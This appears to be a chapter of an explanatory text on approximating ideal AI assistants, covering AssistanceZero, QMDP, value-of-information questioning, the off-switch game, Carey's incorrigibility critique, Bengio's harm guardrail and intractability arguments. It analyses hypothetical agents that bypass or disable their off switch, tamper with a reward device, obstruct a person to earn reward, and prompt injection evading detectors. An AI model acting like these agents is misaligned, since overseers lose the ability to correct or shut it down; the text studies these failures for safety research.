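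The same doubt applies to a machine that supposedly approximates the ideal assistant. An assistant has to act, so the natural measure is regret, the reward it loses compared with the ideal. None of the three kinds of approximation limits regret by itself. A few approximate methods have a bound on regret, such as the myopic rule for making offers, whose expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, but most systems that work on large problems have none.

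### Helping to build an unknown house

The largest assistance game approximately solved by 2025 is in *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues. It is set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see.

The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The goal is one of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The reward for placing or breaking a block is +1 if the change is correct and −1 if it is incorrect.

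Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward in past trials. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but without the plan the trained assistant contributed nothing. A block is worth placing only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an untrained assistant's blocks are mostly wrong, so early training mainly teaches it not to touch blocks. The reward also depends on what the person does, so it is a noisy measure of whether the assistant helped.

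Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the full history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take next
- an estimate of the future reward
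- for every place in the grid, a probability for each type of block the finished house might have there
- a probability for each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations. In each simulation, it picks assistant actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It samples the person's responses from the network's predictions of their actions and uses the network's predictions of the house to estimate rewards. After each round of games, training adjusts the network to match the actions chosen by search, the rewards that followed, the real houses and the person's real actions.

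The third output replaces the posterior. An exact posterior would need a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, while this output has 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 places. It treats the places as independent, so it can't represent that the walls are either all brick or all wood. This loses nothing in predicting the next reward, because the game scores each block separately. If the network gives brick a probability of 0.7 at some place, putting a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the other places contain. The dependence between places matters once the person lays the first brick, and the network then recomputes all its predictions from the longer history.

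The next table shows the results on new houses, with a simulated person who imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the share of the house that the assistant built fell to about zero, so the gains depended on accumulating evidence about the goal. Removing the tree search after training made no difference. The search mattered during training, but by the end the network could choose equally good actions without it. The computationally intensive planning therefore happens once, before the assistant is used.

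The best variant of PPO scored higher partly because it rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made learning easier. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so it can place the blocks itself. Assistance games were meant to remove this conflict of interest, and the original game does so by having the person and the assistant share every reward.

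The assistant also needs a model of the person. Models that simply maximized reward built much faster than real people, predicted real people's actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined imitation of five recorded players with tree search. They completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

In the final test, 16 people each built one house several times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and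 the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

These results are good evidence that an assistant can be useful even when its problem is intractable in the worst case. Houses have a lot of structure, and a person's first few blocks reveal much of it. The results can't show how close the assistant came to the ideal one, because nobody can compute how well the ideal one would have done. The game also doesn't test how an assistant handles permanent mistakes or decides whether to ask a question, because a wrong block is easy to remove and the assistant has no way to ask.

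### Waiting for information that never comes

An approximation can estimate the value of a situation almost perfectly and still lead to useless behaviour. For example, QMDP, a shortcut from Fern and colleagues' tests, assumes the goal will become known after one step. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP for POMDPs in general.

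Suppose a person wants either an omelette or soup, with equal probability, and sits silently at the table. Serving the right dish earns a reward of 1, and serving the wrong one earns −1. Asking a question subtracts 0.1 and gets a truthful answer, while waiting subtracts nothing. There is no discounting.

| Choice | Value according to QMDP | Reward if the assistant sticks to that choice |
|---|---|---|
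| Cook one of the dishes now | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then cook | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier kitchen example, QMDP waits. Since the person does nothing, its belief never changes, and it never cooks anything.

Reducing the penalty for asking doesn't help. QMDP assumes that asking and waiting both lead to complete knowledge, so the penalty is the only difference between them in its calculation. With a penalty of 0.001, it estimates the value of the situation as 1 when the true value is 0.999, an error of a tenth of a percent, yet the assistant still gets 0 instead of 0.999. QMDP always gives an upper bound on the true value, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, but the policy can be bad even when the bound is very tight.

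If waiting carried a penalty of 0.2, QMDP would ask, but only because asking would be the least penalized way to delay a decision. It would instead choose an action that provided no information if that action carried a penalty of 0.05. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the general point that any reduction in uncertainty under a QMDP policy is incidental. A related method, hindsight optimization, errs in the opposite way. According to *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), it assumes that the agent can do nothing to change its uncertainty, so it also has no reason to gather information.

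Tree search doesn't make either assumption, but it can undervalue questions when it has little time. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes this problem for POMCP, a widely used POMDP planner. Information helps only if the agent then uses it correctly, and a short search may not try the right sequence of actions often enough for its estimates to reflect the benefit. In the kitchen, a search that simulates asking and then cooking a random dish gets an average value of −0.1, so asking looks worse than cooking straight away. With unlimited time, the search would find the true value of 0.9.

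QMDP works well when the assistant receives information without having to act to get it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an assistant that listens to instructions such as "Can you pass me the red key?" and watches where the person goes. There are few enough goals to list, so the assistant can update its beliefs exactly under its model of the person, and it uses QMDP only to choose actions. In two simulated environments, it was considerably more helpful than assistants that took the instructions literally. The person keeps moving and talking, so QMDP's assumption that uncertainty will soon disappear is often close to true.

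That study also describes an error that can make an assistant passive even when its inference is exact. If the assistant treats its own past behaviour as evidence of what the person planned for both of them, its inaction so far suggests that the person doesn't need help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating only on the person's actions and words.

### Putting a price on a question

The simplest repair is to compute what an answer would be worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this for assistants based on large language models. Its method, REVOIR, prompts the language model to propose a few readings of an ambiguous request and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates possible answers to a question, updates the scores, and estimates how good the assistant's action would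 be after each answer. The assistant asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is better than acting immediately. In the silent kitchen, this comparison gives 0.9 for asking and 0 for cooking, so the assistant asks.

One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated household cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

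The other test used ambiguous factual questions. Methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty, without considering whether the reply would change what they did, were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction provides the same information as a reply to a clarifying question. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few clarifying questions, and giving them more time to reason generally made them ask fewer.

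Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that asking a question never lowers the expected reward, before subtracting any penalty for asking, if the assistant can choose among the same actions before and after the answer. An approximate agent keeps this property of the ideal agent if it compares enough candidate actions.

The method loses the ability to plan several questions together. Suppose the person wants soup if exactly one of two guests is coming and an omelette otherwise, and each guest is equally likely to come or not. Learning about one guest leaves the right dish as uncertain as before, so a single question is worth −0.1, while two questions are worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore cooks straight away, unless it finds a single question that covers both guests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested their method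 with simulated users and have yet to test it with real ones.

REVOIR also considered only five readings at a time in the factual test. If the language model doesn't propose the correct reading, the assistant gives it no weight. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers on a related problem, in which they generate their own guesses about a person's goal while the person works. A helper that waits too long is of little use, but one that commits too early to a wrong guess can lose a lot of time undoing what it did.

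### The off switch

In the cases so far, these gaps wasted time or spoiled a dinner, but they can also remove a safety property. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that an agent uncertain about a person's preferences has a reason to let that person switch it off.

The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by announcing the plan and letting the person decide whether to press the off switch. A rational person presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so deferring stops the plan when it would do harm and lets it proceed otherwise. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot needs no special rule about off switches,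 because the person's decision is useful information.

The result depends on the person knowing more about U than the robot does. If the robot is already certain of U, it can learn nothing about U from the person's decision, and deferring is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

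Suppose a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The person is slightly unreliable and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. They let a good plan go ahead 73% of the time and practically never let a bad one through. An agent with the exact posterior compares

- acting: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66

and defers.

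Suppose the agent can't compute the posterior and draws five samples from it instead. The probability that all five samples show a good plan is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The agent is then certain that the plan is good. It values acting at 1 and deferring at 0.73, since the person might wrongly stop it, so it bypasses the person. The samples don't affect whether the plan really is good, so its expected reward when it acts is −1.1. In the other 41% of cases, at least one sample shows the danger and the agent almost always defers. Its average reward across both cases is −0.38, compared with 0.66 for the exact agent.

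(With a perfectly rational person, an agent that is certain the plan is good would see no difference between acting and deferring. Any cost of bothering the person would be enough to make it act.)

Five samples are fairly good by the standards of approximate inference. As in the vote over moods, taking the majority gives the right answer, that the plan is probably good, 99% of the time. If the samples miss the bad case, its estimated probability is 0 instead of 0.1, an absolute error of only 0.1. But the decision depends on the probability multiplied by the harm, so when the harm is large, a small error in the probability of an unlikely case can change the decision.

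Taking more samples reduces the chance of missing the bad case, to below 1% with 44 samples. If the bad outcome instead has probability 0.001 and a value of −2,000, acting still has an expected value of about −1, but an agent that takes five samples misses the bad outcome 99.5% of the time. It needs about 4,600 samples to get that chance below 1%. For the same expected harm, an agent needs more computation to notice rarer and worse disasters.

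An approximate posterior can also include the bad cases but give them too little probability. Suppose the exact belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the person is perfectly rational. Deferring is then worth about 0.40 more than acting. If the approximation has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantage falls to 0.004. The agent will then stop consulting the person if doing so reduces utility by even 0.01, perhaps by taking a few seconds of their time.

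Designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the exact posterior. With more uncertainty, it defers more readily but achieves less. They also note that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

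### When the error is in the agent's model

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorem fails just when people most need an off switch. The proof assumes that the robot's posterior is correct, but an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong with the robot.

In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if the robot takes the best action in every other case, the expected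 value is −1.05.

An off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot is sure that continuing is better. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

A faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations where a person can reach its off switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

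Carey writes that a wrong prior causes the same problems after a trivial change to the example. To illustrate with the off-switch numbers, suppose the robot's prior for the bad case is one in a million instead of 0.1, and it assumes that the person gives the wrong order once in 200 times, independently each time. Each order to stop then multiplies the odds of the bad case by 199. The robot puts the probability of the bad case at 0.0002 after one order and 0.04 after two, so acting still has a positive expected value. The probability rises to 0.89 after the third order, and the robot stops, but this is too late if the plan takes effect after the first order. If the prior is zero, the robot explains every order as a mistake.

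Even when its designers specified everything correctly, a robot can end up reasoning as if its prior had excluded the bad case. This happens if its approximation method keeps only a few hypotheses and never proposes that case, or discards it as unlikely before the person objects. Carey points out that designers will have to use heuristics because exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that the theorem would protect people only if those heuristics let the robot learn what matters in every situation where its values might be wrong.

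*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game obeys shutdown requests if certain conditions hold. These include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Such conditions are hard to meet in a household, and an approximate agent would also have to draw the right conclusions from them. Carey prefers guarantees that depend on less, such as one that requires engineers to verify a single small module rather than the robot's whole prior and reward function.

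### A guardrail that looks for the worst plausible case

One response to missed dangers is to search for them deliberately, as Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system checks each action that another AI proposes and estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm, so the designers can block actions whose bound is too high.

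The bound relies on a fact about exact Bayesian updating. Let w be the posterior probability of the true hypothesis, p*(o) the probability it gives to the next observation o, and m(o) the average probability of o over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p*(o)/m(o). The expected value of 1/w after the observation is therefore

$$\sum_{o}p^{*}(o)\cdot\frac{m(o)}{w\,p^{*}(o)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w}$$

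The expected value of 1/w, where w is the posterior probability of the true hypothesis, never rises as the agent observes more. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times its prior value, however long the agent keeps observing.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 95% probability, its posterior always stays above 0.0005. The guardrail can use the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis above that level predicts. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, the real probability of harm can't be higher than that. In the off-switch example, the bad case has a posterior of 0.1, so the guardrail would block the plan.

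The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the set with a known minimum prior, and it requires a definition of harm that the system can evaluate. It can also make the system very cautious, because a single hypothesis that barely passes the threshold can block an action. Up to 2,000 hypotheses can have a posterior of at least 0.0005, and for many useful actions one of them may predict a disaster.

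The proof also uses exact posteriors. If the guardrail estimated them by random sampling, it would need about 9,200 samples to have a 99% chance of drawing a hypothesis whose posterior is 0.0005 at least once. Overestimating the true hypothesis's posterior doesn't break the guarantee, because that hypothesis stays under consideration, but underestimating it can remove the only hypothesis that predicts the harm. An approximation would therefore keep the guarantee if it never underestimated that posterior, but the hardness results for conditional probabilities rule out a fast method that ensures useful accuracy on every network.

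Bengio and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to a proposal called Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain data and another answers questions by weighing those theories, and neither has goals of its own. Neural networks would learn to approximate the posterior during training, so that answering a question doesn't require a new search through all theories. Bengio and colleagues expect the answers to approach the correct Bayesian ones as the system gets more computing power, but the off-switch example shows why a guardrail also needs an estimate of how large its errors are with limited computing power. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the approach.

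## Whether an ideal that nobody can compute can guide design

Since approximations can lose the properties that made the ideal agent attractive, it is fair to ask why designers should start from that ideal at all. The case against it has five steps:

1. The proposal specifies an agent that infers people's values exactly and plans optimally.
2. Exact inference and optimal planning are intractable on the inputs the proposal allows.
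3. Nobody can build a machine that computes an intractable function on all its inputs.
4. So nobody can build the agent that the proposal specifies.
5. So the proposal does not describe an aligned system that anybody can build.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a related argument about checking machines rather than building them. It cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward neural network, in which signals flow only from input to output, has a given alignment property on all its inputs. For architectures that can run any program, the question is undecidable. Großmann concludes that nobody can guarantee general alignment under open-ended conditions, but accepts that engineers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

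If the first three claims are true, nobody can build the specified agent. Somebody might still build an aligned system from the proposal, because a machine may not have to match the ideal exactly to count as aligned. In the kitchen example, asking first has an expected reward of 5.00 and heating the pan straight away has one of 4.08. An assistant that heats the pan is less helpful than the ideal agent, but few people would call it misaligned. The three claims do imply, however, that theorems about the ideal agent don't automatically apply to the machines people build. This is a serious problem because theorems such as the one about the off switch were a large part of the ideal's appeal.

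It is also debatable whether every proposal specifies an agent. Dewey defines an agent, the value learner, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game, which a machine can play well or badly. AssistanceZero plays such a game usefully without computing an exact posterior or an optimal plan. If the goal is only a high score, intractability limits how high the score can get. Designers then have to decide what score is high enough, because the definition of the game doesn't specify one.

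Whether inference is intractable depends on the inputs. Exact inference over ten dishes takes 29 arithmetic operations, so this part of the argument would not apply to a proposal limited to short lists of goals, but proposals for learning human values in general have no such limit.

### The ideal as a specification

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. Defenders of the ideal agent can treat its formula as specifying only what to compute. Programmers do the same when they define sorting as returning the same items in increasing order, without specifying which of many algorithms to use.

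Nate Soares defended this approach in a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He asked readers to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Computing speed would not be an obstacle, and the goal is much simpler than human values, but nobody knew how to write the program.

Researchers did know how to make such a computer maximize a score that arrives from outside. A version of AIXI limited to programs up to some size would do it. Each of its hypotheses is a program that might be producing the score, but the computer treats that program as a black box. It can use the program to predict the score but can't identify carbon atoms inside it, so it can't count diamonds. If the score comes from a device that the computer can reach, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open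 the device and change the score. More computing power would only make the computer better at finding this plan.

Soares used chess to illustrate the value of an impractical solution. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculating machine follows from the last by necessity and chess moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. That program is far too slow to run, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion only 47 years later, after several further ideas, such as a way to skip hopeless lines of play. But Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and a faster machine would not have made up for that. According to Soares, the purpose of a solution like Shannon's is to find the concepts that practical programs will need, "not to run the resulting algorithms".

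The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* defines the term as working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than physics allows. *infinite data compute arguments in alignment* justifies the method by pointing out that removing the limits on data and computing power can't make a problem harder, because any solution to the original problem still works and can leave the extra resources unused. So if we can't solve a problem with unlimited data and computing power, we can't solve it with a real computer either.

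This inference works in only one direction, since a solution that needs unlimited computing power may have no practical counterpart. It also requires that only the machine gets the extra power. The Boltzmann likelihood gives it to the person too, by assuming that people compute perfect Q-values before they make random errors, which changes the problem rather than relaxing it. More computing power would have let the Boltzmann model reach its answer about the gem puzzle sooner, but would not have corrected it.

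### Symbols that nobody has defined

The ideal agent itself is unfinished by the standards of unbounded analysis. *Unbounded analysis* describes an imaginary researcher who writes that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness. The researcher uses a symbol for goodness and discovers only while programming that nobody has defined it.

The ideal agent's formula contains similar symbols, which stand for rewards and likelihoods. In a kitchen with three dishes, the designer can replace them with numbers. For human values in general, the designer would have to specify how values lead to actions, including every kind of mistake. Christiano's easy goal inference problem is unsolved even with unlimited computing power, so a fast algorithm for exact inference would not complete the program. Here the method identifies an obstacle unrelated to speed, which is what Soares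 wanted it to do.

*Unbounded analysis* also acknowledges some pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the interesting part of a problem. For example, researchers wanted to understand how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals. An agent with unlimited computing power could check this by simulating the successor exactly. But it would have to be larger than its successor, and the researchers wanted to allow successors at least as capable as the agent. Work on this problem remained theoretical for about nine years, and the article still calls the best solution unsatisfactory.

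The ideal assistant has this kind of gap because an exact agent never has to decide which hypotheses to leave out. That choice led the five-sample agent to bypass its off switch, and designers can't get direct guidance on it from the ideal. They can recognize the failure afterwards by comparing the approximate agent's decision with the exact one in a small example, but they can't make that comparison for a large problem.

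Some readers of Soares's essay thought that assuming unlimited computing power directs attention to the wrong problems. One argued that the assumption encourages designers to imagine a machine with a single true model of the world, and then to worry about what happens to the goal of making diamonds if that model contains no carbon atoms. A real machine would switch between rough and detailed models, and its designers would instead have to make sure that "carbon" refers to the same thing in all of them.

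Another reader, Jacob Cannell, compared modern AI to computer graphics, where engineers choose among approximations by experiment and rarely prove anything about them. Soares replied that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which applied large sets of hand-written rules, could have said the same. They would have overlooked Bayesian networks, which later replaced a whole class of such rules. Cannell answered that these networks replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that artificial neural networks were replacing far more of them.

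The history of AI since 2015 supports Cannell's view of how people build capable systems, because today's leading models are neural networks that developers improve largely by experiment. Experiments work well for capability because developers can see how well a system performs, for example from a chess program's results. Cannell suggested testing benevolence experimentally too, while gradually making the machines larger and more intelligent. People could judge the results directly in simple cases, but in complicated ones they would need some account of what a benevolent machine ought to have done, which the ideal was supposed to provide.

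### Acting "as if"

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about minds. The psychologist John Anderson introduced rational analysis, a method of explaining a mental ability by working out the best way to achieve a goal in a given environment and predicting that people do roughly that. The functions this method produces are often NP-hard to compute. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend the method by arguing that people only behave as if they computed these functions, much as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics.

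van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examined five possible meanings of "as if" and argued that none of them solves the problem. Each has a counterpart in the design of machines.

| What "as if" might mean | Objection for minds | Counterpart in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The brain gets the answer by physical means other than computing | No known physical system solves NP-hard problems quickly | Exotic hardware |
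| The brain computes unconsciously, without explicit rules | Intractability applies to every algorithm | A neural network |
| Evolution or learning did the computing in advance | People handle an unlimited range of new inputs | Training before use |
| The brain uses a heuristic | The heuristic computes a different function | An approximation with no error bound |
| The brain approximates the answer within some bound | This is often intractable too | An approximation with a proven error bound |

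Computing in advance seems the most promising approach for machines. AssistanceZero, for example, did its computationally intensive planning during training. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that storing the right answer to every input would avoid intractability, but they consider this implausible for abilities such as understanding new sentences.

A neural network can generalize to inputs it has never seen, but a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 limits what even unlimited training could achieve. The theorem applies to circuits whose size is polynomial in the size of the input, however long they take to find. If such circuits could solve an NP-hard problem exactly for every input size, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists don't expect this. A trained network of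 manageable size is essentially such a circuit, so it almost certainly can't compute the ideal agent's answers on all inputs.

The objection to heuristics is strongest when applied to machines. Let f be the function that the ideal specifies, and let f_H be the function that a fast heuristic H computes. If f is intractable, f_H must differ from f on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise adding a finite table of corrections to H would give a fast algorithm for f. A psychologist who explains an ability by both f and H therefore makes contradictory predictions about infinitely many cases. Engineers who prove that f is safe and then install H still have to show that f_H is safe.

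(van Rooij and colleagues describe NP-hard functions as requiring exponential time, which is no longer true of 3-SAT. Their argument needs only the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm.)

In other respects, the argument about minds doesn't apply to machines. People recognize faces and understand sentences within a second or so, which means that any function that correctly describes these abilities must be feasible to compute. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the tractability constraint. Nobody has observed a machine inferring human values exactly, so there is no comparable success to explain. Intractability shows that no machine can feasibly compute the ideal on all inputs, but it doesn't show that the ideal misdescribes what we want from a machine.

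The constraint does apply to the ideal agent's model of the person, because that model describes real people. This is a reason against using likelihoods that assume the person plans optimally.

### Hard problems with easy instances

A common reply to the hardness results is that they concern the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that NP-hardness rules out a fast, fully general algorithm, but that a machine might solve the particular instance it faces by exploiting some regularity, or avoid the need to solve it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that people who use complexity theory to predict weak AI overlook additional resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

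In mathematics, for example, no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Even with a limit on the length of the proof, the problem is NP-complete. Yet OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, that its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis and proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

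According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation within days. Cook reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The models needed only one proof of each result, not a method that works for every statement, and in both cases there was a proof they could find.

The refutation also shows that worst-case theory can differ from practice in the opposite direction, since Szeider calculates that the new algorithm brings no gain on any input a computer could store. According to Computational Complexity, the result also yields no faster algorithm for some other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through n cities. The best algorithms for that problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

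Engineers have found ways to work with problems that are harder in theory than 3-SAT. Großmann lists model checking among the hardness results. The task is to determine whether a system always obeys a rule about its behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It is PSPACE-complete, but companies routinely use it to find faults in computer chips. For a system with N states and a rule of length k, the standard method takes time roughly proportional to

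$$N\cdot 2^{k}$$

A rule of length 10 multiplies the work by about a thousand, and a rule of length 100 by about 10³⁰. Engineers write short rules, so they largely control this source of difficulty, although N can still be enormous. Großmann accepts that the hardness results for alignment are also worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

These examples show that the hardness of the general problem doesn't make a useful assistant impossible. They are weaker evidence that an assistant will choose well when it matters, because most decisions about people can't be checked the way mathematics can. A program can check a proof line by line, so a failed attempt only wastes time. But nobody knows a short, easily checked proof for a claim such as "the probability that this person would object is 0.03", since confirming it means summing over all the possible value systems.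 Complexity theorists have designed question-and-answer protocols for checking such sums, but the machine that answers the questions must be able to compute the sums itself.

Mathematicians can also set aside a problem that a machine fails to solve, but an assistant has to choose what to do in every situation it encounters, and doing nothing may be harmful too.

Some people benefit from making the instances hard. Cryptography relies on problems that anyone can generate quickly but others can't feasibly solve. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that one can construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann also cites experiments with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Programs for detecting these instructions did little better than chance when the attackers manipulated the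 context. An assistant that reads its user's email could easily face such attacks, and its success with ordinary messages would be poor evidence of how it would respond to them.

Unfamiliar situations can cause similar problems even without an attacker. An assistant tested on meals for one household might later order food for a hospital, where hundreds of diets, allergies and delivery times interact and few of the patterns it relied on at home would hold.

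### Naming the easy cases

van Rooij and colleagues don't want to abandon rational analysis. They propose restricting f to the inputs that people normally encounter. A bird can fly in ordinary weather, but not in a violent storm with winds that change in arbitrarily complex ways, and a good explanation of its flight includes the range of conditions in which it works.

In their procedure, the researcher first checks whether f is intractable. If it is, the researcher puts plausible limits on some features of the input, which gives a restricted function f′, and tests whether f′ is tractable. If no plausible limits make the function tractable, the researcher has to revise the original assumptions about the goal or the environment. Within the normal range of inputs, f and f′ agree, so people behave as if they computed f, but outside that range their behaviour may not resemble f.

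A designer who answers the hardness results by pointing to easy instances can follow the same procedure. The proposal then includes the restriction that makes those instances easy, along with some evidence that the machine will stay within it. Restrictions that make parts of the assistant's problem easier differ in how well the machine could detect a violation.

| Restriction | What becomes feasible | Can the machine check it? |
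|---|---|---|
| A short list of value systems | An exact posterior | It can check the length, but not whether the list includes the person's real values |
| Traits that affect one another only locally | An exact posterior | Yes for its own model, but not for the real person |
| Offers that the person can ignore without harm | Near-optimal help from a myopic rule | Only if it understands what could harm the person |
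| No permanent mistakes | Learning by trial and error | Only if it can predict the consequences of each action |

The machine can verify facts about its own model much more easily than facts about the world. It therefore needs a rule, such as asking the person or handing over control, for when it might have left the range it was designed for. If the designers choose that rule badly, proofs about the machine's behavior within that range won't help.

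Restricting the inputs also makes the proposal less ambitious. Designers could use proofs and tests to support the claim that an assistant helps one person, who can refuse any offer, cook from a menu of ten dishes. To do the same for the claim that an assistant learns what people value, they would need to find restrictions that hold throughout human life.

### How hard people's own judgements are

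People often judge within seconds that an action is wrong. By the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, the computation behind such judgements must be tractable. If a machine only has to match these judgements, it may not need to solve the problems that make the ideal agent intractable.

Ethical theories offer less hope of a simple target. Stenseke studied the computational problems that three of them pose:

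- Consequentialism judges actions by their results. An agent that follows it has to search through combinations of actions, infer causes from uncertain evidence, and plan in situations it can only partly observe.
- Deontology judges actions by rules and duties. Difficulties arise from very general rules, from other people's strategies, and from the logic and meaning of the rules themselves.
- Virtue ethics concerns good character, which an agent develops through experience, so the main difficulty is learning.

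Most of these problems are intractable, and some are undecidable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but this rules out only perfection. The results apply to every kind of computation, so perfect moral people are impossible too if human thought is a form of computation, yet we don't normally conclude that nobody can act well.

In Stenseke's salad bar example, a limited agent can choose a salad quickly by taking every ingredient that tastes good by itself. With 30 ingredients, this requires 30 decisions instead of a comparison of more than a billion salads, but it can combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. A moral reasoner faces a similar tradeoff between considering many people and considering how their interests interact. With a budget of a million evaluations, it can examine every pair among 1,414 people, every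 group of three among 182, or every possible group among 19. If it considered each person separately, it could include a million people, but it would miss any conflict between them.

Stenseke suggests that if human moral thinking is limited to tractable computations, complexity results can help determine which problems a follower of an ethical theory can reasonably be expected to solve. Philosophers could then restrict the theory to those problems, as van Rooij and colleagues restrict f.

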